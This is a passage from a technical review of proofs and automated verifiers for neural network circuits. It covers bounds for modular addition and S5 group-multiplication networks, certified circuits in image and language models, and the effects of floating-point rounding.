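| Effect on an answer a quarter-turn away | −0.43 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

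We can draw each effect as the height of a rectangle 30° wide, or 0.524 radians. For the right answer, the rectangles have a total area of 1.366 × 0.524 = 0.715, compared with 0.667 for the integral. For the answer a quarter-turn away, the total area and the integral are both 0.

If s is 15° instead, six neurons are on and all the heights change, but the area for the right answer is 0.641. We can know that the total will be close to ⅔ without listing the active neurons for each input.

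### Bounding the error

Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The linear half, x/2, is easy to describe with matrices, and its integral is zero at a neuron's main frequency. The absolute-value half carries out the pizza algorithm. He, Wang and colleagues later found further evidence for this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studied networks that add modulo 23. Replacing ReLU with |x| after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x lowered accuracy to 4%, about the same as guessing.

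Without the factor of ½, the curve is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| × cos(kc + 2φ)

and its area is 4/3 × cos(k(a+b−c)). Its slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width w, this adds up to an error of at most w²/2 if the phase is in the middle and w² if it is at the edge. The error can be larger still if the phase lies outside the rectangle, which can happen when the rectangles are placed side by side.

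The output phases are also not exactly doubled. Shifting the angle of a cosine by δ changes its value by at most δ, so the full bound is

error ≤ Σ ( 2 × ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx + wᵢ × |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| )

where each integral runs over the neuron's own rectangle. There is one term per neuron, and a, b and c don't appear. Once we have the phases and widths, a single pass over the 512 neurons covers every input and every possible answer. Running the layer on all 3,481 inputs takes about 230 million multiplications for its first matrix alone. Extracting and confirming the phases takes extra work, and Yip and colleagues left a linear-time version of that step for later.

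The relative error is the error divided by 0.85, the average size of the area under h. An explanation that always predicted zero would have a relative error of 1, so any bound below 1 counts as non-vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The true errors are strong evidence that the layer approximates this integral. The bounds establish part of this with little computation, but a bound below 1 is a weak standard. If a equals b and the four frequencies are equally strong, the idealised margin over the closest wrong answer is about 2.8 on the scale of h. The proved bounds allow this margin to be wrong by up to 3.7, so they can't guarantee the right answer, although the true errors would change the margin by less than 0.5. The bound also leaves out some smaller terms, including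 the neurons' biases and the route that bypasses the layer. It is therefore not yet a compact proof of the network's accuracy.

### Results for 151 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 have fewer than ten exceptions. In 78 of those 100, the output phases closely follow the doubled input phases at every main frequency.

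These 100 networks have 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of them (82%), the true errors are all below 0.1. For those 295, the median bound is 0.40, or 0.47 in relative terms after dividing by 0.85, and 99% of the bounds are non-vacuous. The method therefore works in many cases besides the main example. But these bounds apply only to cases that had already passed two checks, so we can infer little from them about the other 51 networks.

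### Why the bound is more than ten times too high

The invented layer shows one reason. For N evenly spaced neurons of equal strength, the slope bound is 2π²/N. With 12 neurons, the bound is 1.64, which is vacuous because it is larger than any area h can have. The true error never exceeds 0.1.

The slope bound assumes that the curve moves away from the top of each rectangle as fast as possible, always in the direction that adds to the total error. But where the curve rises through the middle of a rectangle's top, it is below the top on one side and above it on the other, and the two errors mostly cancel. The bound discards their signs, as the recursive bound did for the product of four matrices.

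Uneven spacing between the phases also increases the bound. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would give about the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, although Yip and colleagues call the spacing roughly uniform. If these neurons were evenly spaced and equally strong, their spacing would contribute at most about 0.2 to the relative bound. Instead it contributes about 0.54, and the imperfect doubling of phases adds the other 0.16.

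Too many neurons in one stretch of the circle can partly make up for too few in the next. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently, and they attribute the loose bound to their incomplete understanding of how the network integrates.

The network doesn't need evenly spaced phases to give the right answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar ReLU network with random input phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. This result is about typical phases, so a bound for a particular network still has to use that network's actual phases.

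An exact symmetry would help more. He, Wang and colleagues analysed an idealised network that uses x² in place of ReLU, represents every frequency equally and has perfectly balanced phases. Its unwanted terms cancel except at two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, which each get half the boost of the right answer. The remainder in this network has an exact formula, so it doesn't need a worst-case bound.

### A remainder that repairs the algorithm

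The pizza formula should describe the logits of these networks, but in the main example it explains only 86% of their variance, while the clock formula explains 98%. Such percentages need careful interpretation, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits generated from the other. Even so, the pizza formula was clearly incomplete.

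When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula explained 85%. The missing part was in the linear half, which contributes nothing at a neuron's main frequency.

Neurons also respond weakly at other frequencies, which the explanation had treated as part of the remainder. The strongest of these *secondary frequencies* is usually twice the main one, and its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. This holds for the frequencies of about 84% of neurons across the other networks. The secondary frequency adds a term proportional to

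−cos(k(a−b)) × cos(k(a+b−c))

to the logits. When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is −1, so this term favours the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. When a equals b, it works against the right answer, but there the algorithm has margin to spare.

Suppose the main term has a strength of 12 and the secondary term a strength of 3. Without the secondary term, the boost to the right answer ranges from 0 for opposite numbers to 12 for equal ones. With it, the boost ranges from 3 to 9. The boost then depends less on the distance between a and b, which is why the clock formula fits better.

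Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at double the frequency in one of their networks and suggested that the circles form to compensate for opposite pairs. But they judged the circles insignificant for the final predictions, because accuracy was still 99.7% without them. These findings are compatible because Yip and colleagues agree that the absolute-value half would work on its own, and the repair mostly increases margins that are already positive. Those increases hardly affect an ablation score based on accuracy, but a worst-case bound depends on the smallest margins.

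The difference between the two algorithms may also matter less than it first seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its positions in several cycles.

### Other nonlinear layers

The same approach could work for any layer whose neurons can be arranged so that neighbours make nearly the same contribution on every input and their strengths match the gaps between them. We could then replace the sum with an integral and bound the difference. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an arrangement takes a lot of labour and mathematical exploration, and that practical use would require automated tools. Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because its integral has a simple exact solution.

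*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes a cruder approach that doesn't require an integral. A crosscoder describes a network's activity across several layers as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The paper outlines how to build a compact proof from such a description, using the inequality ReLU(x) ≤ |x| to bound the error that arises when several features affect the same neuron.

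## What does it show when the proof fails?

Researchers already had a good idea of how the max-of-four and modular addition networks worked, so when a proof gave a poor bound, they could attribute it to the error terms. Networks that multiply elements of a *group* are a harder case, because two teams that studied them disagreed about the algorithm. A third team then used compact proofs to compare the explanations.

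A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The example here is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each element determines where the object in each place goes, and xy means doing y, then x. The order matters. If y swaps places 1 and 2 and x swaps places 2 and 3, then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 3, while yx moves it to place 2.

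The network receives x and y and has to output xy. There are 14,400 possible inputs and 120 possible answers. The network has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer.

### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For S5, we can use the 5-by-5 matrices that reorder a list of five numbers. These matrices never change a list of five equal numbers, and removing the direction spanned by such lists leaves the four-dimensional *standard representation*. The *sign representation* assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps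 and −1 to the others.

In their account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. The trace is highest when that matrix is the identity, which happens when z = xy. In their main network, the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for xy raised the loss, the error measure used in training, from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from random guessing. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how neurons with a ReLU multiply two matrices.

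Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They explained the network with *cosets*. The 24 rearrangements that leave place 5 alone form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Swapping places 1 and 5 after each of them gives the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1, which form a coset of that subgroup. In 228 networks trained on S5 and the larger group S6, nearly every neuron's input from x or y was almost constant on each coset of some subgroup.

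Here is their example of a neuron that responds to whether xy moves place 5 to place 1:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if x moves this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added if y moves place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If y moves place 5 to place 2 and x moves place 2 to place 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. They cancel only when y moves place 5 to the same place that x moves to place 1, which means xy moves place 5 to place 1. So if the neuron is on, we can rule out the 24 answers in that coset. If it is off, the sum may have been zero or negative, and other neurons have to supply the missing information. Neurons for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify xy.

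### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The standard representation permutes a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, p for x and q for y, and a direction *a* that all the neurons for that set share. Measuring the five vectors along *a* gives five numbers, a₁ to a₅. If x moves place j to place p, and y moves place q to place k, the neuron's input is aⱼ − aₖ. If a₁ to a₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with p = 1 and q = 5, this is exactly the neuron in the table.

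The new account also fixes the output weights and says how the neurons combine. There is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and when it is on, it lowers the logits of answers that move place q to place p relative to all others. Adding up the 25 neurons gives

logit of z = constant − Σₖ ReLU(a_w(k) − aₖ), where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

and w(k) is the place to which w moves place k. For the right answer, w moves nothing, so every term in the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, w rearranges the five numbers. If they are all different, at least one place must receive a larger number than it had, so the logit is lower. With the numbers above, the best wrong answer comes from swapping two neighbouring numbers, and the margin is 2.

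The formula depends on x, y and z only through w. Every input therefore produces the same 120 logits, attached to different answers, and the margin is always the same. We can find it by running the idealised model once, on any input. (The networks usually have a few neurons for the sign representation as well, and these have the same property.)

This account also answers a question that Chughtai and colleagues had left open, which is why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard representation multiplied by the sign. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, so it needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the other representation has ten members, so it needs 10² = 100 neurons. This explains a tendency across networks, but as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, we still discover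 which representations a particular network has learned only after training it.

Theory now supports part of the account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training almost always drives each neuron towards a single representation, with weights of the simple form that Wu and colleagues observed. Their proof assumes an idealised training process and neurons that use x² in place of ReLU. For groups like S5, where order matters, it covers individual neurons but not how they combine.

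### The verifier

Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a program that takes a network and a label for each neuron, and returns a lower bound on accuracy:

1. It builds the idealised model from the labels.
2. It computes the idealised model's margin from a single run.
3. For each of the 14,400 inputs, it bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised model's in the harmful direction.
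4. It counts the inputs for which this difference is smaller than the margin. By the margin argument used for the max-of-four networks, the real network must get these right.

The program also checks the labels: the group must really permute the proposed vectors, and the neurons must share a direction.

The third step requires most of the computation. To shorten it, the program computes the activity of the 128 neurons in both networks for every input, but only one logit, for the right answer. It bounds the other 119 using the fact that the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. Here the vectors are the differences in activity between the networks and the output weights. This bound ignores any cancellation between neurons, but it reduces the main calculation from about 221 million multiplications to about 1.8 million. The measured running time fell by much less,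 to 0.75 seconds on average from 2.20 for brute force.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 whose average accuracy, measured by brute force, was 100%. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for nearly half, and the average guaranteed accuracy over all 100 was 50.4%.

They inspected the networks and found that 55 fit the explanation, with an average bound of 91.7%. Those 55 account for essentially all of the overall average of 50.4%, so the proof gave bounds near zero for the other 45. The averages also imply that ten of the networks that fit the explanation had an average bound of only about 54% to 77%, presumably because the proof loses too much in the third step.

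As with the max-of-four proofs, the running time doesn't include the search for an explanation, which here meant finding the labels. That process was fragile, and Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. They also tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence, but got no meaningful result.

### How the other networks differ

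**In some networks, the neurons for a representation don't share a direction.** They use different sets of five numbers, so their sum no longer depends only on w. The margin can then vary from input to input, and one run isn't enough to establish it for all inputs. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck at a poor solution.

**In others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron.** The sum is then incomplete, and again the margin may depend on the input. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. This may be partly because the networks are too small. One of the five-dimensional representations of S5 needs at least 12 vectors, and therefore at least 144 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues found this representation in some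 of their networks, but their main example network had only 128 neurons.

Missing pairs are more common in other groups. The explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

All the networks Wu and colleagues examined, including the ones they couldn't explain, have the properties the two earlier teams reported. Each neuron uses a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets. Anyone who looked only at individual neurons would probably have concluded that the explanation fit all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues learned that it didn't when they tried to prove bounds and failed.

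Excluding these networks makes the 91.7% look better than it should. The researchers found the two departures by examining networks with poor bounds, and the verifier itself checks for a shared direction, so some of the excluded networks had to fail. The 50.4% is a fairer measure of how well the researchers understand a newly trained network.

### Reading a bound of zero

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on cosets, and it guaranteed 0% for every network. They report that they couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

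The coset explanation's main observation is correct, even though the proof fails. In any network that fits the new account, the neurons are constant on cosets, as the worked example shows. But the observation leaves too much unspecified. It requires the numbers for x and y to cancel on one coset, but doesn't specify how far from zero their sum must be elsewhere. It barely constrains the output weights and doesn't constrain the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit. A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The idealised coset models did have positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was larger than those margins.

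The proof may also be at fault. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. They tried to be fair to the coset account by training networks without a bias, and the bound was still zero. But they support a rival explanation, and a better proof might exist.

So a bound of zero can come from a wrong explanation, a true but incomplete one, or a clumsy proof. In a network this small, we can start to tell these apart by running every input and measuring the true distance between the two models. If the distance is small but the bound on it is large, the problem is the proof. If the distance is large, the explanation is incomplete or wrong, and someone has to look at the weights to find out which.

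A tight bound is much stronger evidence, because it would be hard to get by luck. The verifier compares the real and idealised networks neuron by neuron, so a network that reached the same answers by another method would almost certainly fail. Experiments provide separate support for the 55 networks that fit, because replacing all the weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss every time. The bound still doesn't show that the explanation is the only good one, and two descriptions that lead to the same idealised model would get the same score.

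### The same experiments without cosets

Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with causal interventions. They predicted that reversing the sign of the numbers for x alone would stop them cancelling with the numbers for y, while reversing both would do no harm. They also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because a neuron would then be off only when the sum was zero. The results matched these predictions, and Stander and colleagues described the last one as a very strange property that doesn't follow from the representation account.

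Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset explanation can't apply. These are the average accuracies over 128 networks of each kind:

| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
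| Reverse the sign for x or y alone | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effect sizes differ, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but every change has an effect in the same direction. In both cases, as in the earlier addition networks, the linear half of ReLU cancels out across neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful activity and makes a network that is already correct more confident.

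The addition networks may still use something like cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together when we step around the circle by a fixed amount, and finds that neurons respond to them even when the modulus is prime. A looser version of the coset explanation might therefore apply to both tasks. But the version that Stander and colleagues tested relies on exact subgroups, and their interventions would have given much the same results even if there were no such subgroups.

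Different results from the interventions could have counted heavily against the coset account. If reversing both signs had destroyed accuracy, for instance, that would have seriously undermined the idea that the two numbers cancel. Passing was weaker evidence, because networks with a different algorithm pass too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two earlier teams' proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent, and the mechanisms do conflict on how the neurons compute the product. But the two teams' observations of single neurons were compatible, and interventions that tested only one account were unlikely to reveal this.

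## What can automated verifiers certify about circuits?

Wu and colleagues wrote their verifier for one kind of network and one explanation of it. General-purpose verifiers for neural networks also exist, and researchers mostly use them to check that tiny changes to an image can't change a network's answer. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. If it can't, it runs out of time or reports a possible violation. This may be a real input that produces the forbidden output, or it may only mean that the verifier's bounds on the network's output were too loose.

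These tools don't need an explanation of the network. But the region they check is usually a small neighbourhood around one input, whereas the compact proofs covered every input the network could receive.

### Bounds for two neurons

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the network outputs the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, and a verifier has to prove that it stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

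Interval propagation gives each neuron a range of 0 to 1 but doesn't track that the two neurons are always equal, so it can only bound the output between −1 and 1.

A method called CROWN instead bounds each neuron between two straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = ½, this upper bound is 0.5 for every x, and by symmetry the output is at least −0.5. These bounds are tighter, but still not tight enough.

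The verifier can then split the region at x = 0. On the negative side both neurons are off, and on the positive side both equal x, so the output is exactly 0 on both sides. Splitting always works for ReLU networks in principle, but each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### Joining a circuit to its network

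In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these methods, to find circuits. A claim about a circuit compares two networks, so they joined the original network and a copy into one. They held everything outside the circuit constant in the copy and gave both the same input. The verifier then bounded the difference between the two outputs.

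One of their small examples adds a third neuron to the two above, and this neuron passes x through unchanged. The full network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, and the third neuron alone outputs x. The difference between these outputs is the output of the two-neuron network we just bounded, so the third neuron is a circuit that provably matches the whole network.

To find circuits in image networks, Hadad and colleagues removed parts one at a time and kept each removal only if the remaining circuit passed a test. The ordinary version required the circuit's score for the right class to stay within a set tolerance of the network's on three images. The provable version required this for every image that differed from one of those three by at most ε in each pixel. Both versions set the removed parts to zero.

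| Task | Parts in the network | ε | Circuit size, ordinary test | Circuit size, proved | Ordinary circuits that held across the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Animals and vehicles | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
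| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The taxiing network outputs a number rather than a class, so the test compared that number. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average.

All the proved circuits held across the region, as the method guarantees. More interestingly, the guarantee required only about one to three extra parts. The low rates for the ordinary circuits are less impressive, because each removal was tested on only three images. Testing each removal on a few hundred slightly altered images would be fairer and probably narrow the gap.

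The rates also depend on what counts as agreement. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the right class keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits for the digits passed.

Larger regions need larger circuits. When ε for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and a circuit that large is hard to call an explanation.

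Hadad and colleagues also tested robustness to replaced activity. They held the circuit's input fixed and applied a pessimal ablation to the parts outside the circuit, using only activity that other inputs in a region can produce. Depending on the task, 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation passed. These rates exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the total for the animals and vehicles task. The proved circuits for that task kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

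### Four meanings of "smallest"

A search that removes parts one at a time can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the three-neuron example, removing either ReLU neuron alone changes the output, so the search keeps all three neurons, even though removing both ReLU neurons would leave the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a network of six parts. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the network outputs the XOR of all six parts:

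- v₁ = b
- v₂ = v₃ = a
- v₄ = v₅ = a XOR b
- v₆ = 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always b. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs b for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts: v₁ is essential, though v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃: removing v₂ and v₃ together would be harmless |
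| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄: a XOR (a XOR b) = b |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(Hadad and colleagues' own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is v₁ to v₅. But it is locally minimal too, since removing any one of those five changes the output.)

The search can't get stuck in this way if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass then always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds under two conditions if the circuit must pass both robustness tests at once. First, the region for replaced activity must contain the region for inputs. Second, any mixture of activity from different inputs must be activity that some single input could produce. Real networks probably seldom meet the second condition exactly, because neurons that receive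 the same input vary together.

The same property also lets them put a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. If removing a group of neurons breaks the network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from that group. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore at least as large as the smallest set that contains a neuron from every such group. For the digit network, they checked groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier runs per image. In some cases, the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit as small as this bound.

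### A circuit built for the solver

Language models take discrete text, so another option is to verify a circuit on a fixed list of prompts. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does this with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The solver checks four properties:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a short written program on every listed prompt.
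- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't change the answer.
- Every connection in the circuit affects the answer to at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the final internal vector don't change the answer.

All four held on 128 inputs for each of two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 weights, one circuit for closing quotation marks and one for closing brackets.

Somani then tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. A bracket circuit selected using 256 prompts was correct on all of them, but on only 247 of 256 new prompts. Using 512 prompts for selection raised the score on new prompts to 255 of 256. A third attempt was correct on 512 of 512 prompts, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

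So Somani changed the model instead, removing its normalisation steps, which rescale the internal vectors, and replacing two attention heads with written rules that choose tokens by identity and position. Somani then retrained only the weights that carry information through those two heads. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections: from the input to an early layer of neurons, from there to one of the rewritten heads, and from that head to the answer. All four properties hold on 1,280 prompts, and checking them took 67 seconds.

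The fourth property has an exact formula. If each entry of the final vector changes by at most ε, the margin falls by at most

ε × Σ |u_right − u_wrong|

where u_right and u_wrong are the output weights for the two answers. The smallest ε that could change any answer was about 0.015.

Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first property. The fourth adds more because it covers infinitely many internal states. But none of this establishes that the original model closes quotation marks this way. Before the two heads were replaced, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads removed, so it had another way to produce those answers. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

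### Attention near one input

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and verifies statements about its attention, such as which token gets the most weight. It verifies them over a region that contains all token vectors whose entries each differ from the originals by at most ε.

A verifier can tighten ordinary bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so if the first is 0.5, the second can be at most 0.3. The first weight is therefore always the largest, by at least 0.2.

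This table gives the share of cases in which they certified that the same token keeps the most attention. The last column is the share in which a search for a counterexample failed, so it is an approximate upper limit:

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
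| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, is the largest model in any of these studies. Each input took about 45 minutes. For GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues also certified the next word itself on 20 of 50 inputs, or 45 of 50 when they considered only the 20 most likely words.

Only the first-layer results are strictly proofs. For later layers, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a proven allowance, but in practice they use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a four-layer test network, the proven allowance was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. It is this large because errors grow with depth, which also makes compact proofs so loose. Zhang and colleagues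 found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and ε, which is reassuring but not a proof.

The regions are also very small. By their estimate, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the region contains no text except the original. They also tried a region up to 3,500 times wider, made of blends of five paraphrases, but only on the first layer of BERT-tiny. There they certified the most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other.

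Even over small regions, certification can expose differences between heads in a published circuit. Earlier work on the giving task had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to a repeated name. At an ε of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's attention on all 60 test prompts and the other's on only one. The second head attended as described on only 36 of the 60 prompts even when they were unaltered.

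### Verifying a stand-in

Another approach is to verify a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network. As with an idealised model, a proof about the surrogate applies to the network only to the extent that we can bound the difference between them.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose one surrogate with such a bound. A weighted automaton reads a sequence while moving between a fixed number of states. It multiplies the weights of the moves along each possible path and adds the products. Agarwal and colleagues build one by tabulating a one-layer transformer's output for every combination of a sequence beginning and a sequence ending, then taking a low-rank approximation of the table. The automaton's error is at most the approximation's error times a factor that depends on the sequence length, the vocabulary and the number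 of states.

The table grows exponentially with sequence length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, prefixes of two tokens would need about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real transformer.

Written programs are much easier to check. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language, C-RASP, that can express many of the tasks transformers learn. A program for balanced brackets, for example, counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts a sequence if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a form that existing checkers accept, and can prove, for instance, that two programs give the same answer on sequences of every length. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds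 per task. But they learn the programs from examples, not from a trained network's weights, so their proofs don't bound how far any particular network departs from the program.

A program that matches a network on some examples can still differ from it on other inputs. Somani found such a case with a surrogate for another quotation-mark circuit. A proposed program agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver then found a counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. On this input the program chose a double quotation mark, while the surrogate and the original circuit chose a single one.

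### Rounding

Like the compact proofs, most of these proofs ignore rounding. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A neuron that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it adds the two large numbers first. Different hardware may add in different orders, so the same weights can give different answers.

A verifier that ignores rounding errors can certify a network that fails when it runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that a proof about the exact version of a network does not automatically hold for the deployed one. It also cites work from 2020 that used rounding errors to break robustness claims.

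For some networks, we can prove that no rounding takes place. If every number in a layer's sums is a whole multiple of the same power of two, and the absolute values in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴ times that power, then every partial sum is exact, in any order. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) used this rule, or a bound on rounding error where the rule didn't apply, to certify 12 of 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. One of them checks card numbers, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings. The certificates don't hold on hardware set to use 16-bit arithmetic. Trained weights rarely fit the rule, so a proof about a trained network usually has to bound the rounding error and show that the margin exceeds it.

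Engineers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it, so the proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. TorchLean addresses this by using a single definition for running, training and verifying the network. TorchLean is written in Lean, a language whose small core checks every step of a proof, and includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. It can also recheck bounds from faster, untrusted verifiers.

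On 30 robustness problems for a network that reads digits, TorchLean proved none with interval propagation and six with CROWN. An outside verifier that also optimised the bounding lines reported 13, but these become TorchLean results only after Lean has rechecked them. The six proved with CROWN use Lean's ordinary fast arithmetic, whose operations Lean's core can't check, so they don't fully account for rounding errors. The exact model of 32-bit arithmetic is much slower. One stage in the design of a small controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in standard software. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but this requires assuming that the processors' code matches TorchLean's definitions.

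## How much of a language model's computation is left unexplained?

The certified claims about language models each cover one behaviour, and nobody has an idealised model of a whole language model. Researchers who want to describe everything a model does usually train a second, simpler network to reproduce the model's internal activity, then track what it fails to reproduce.

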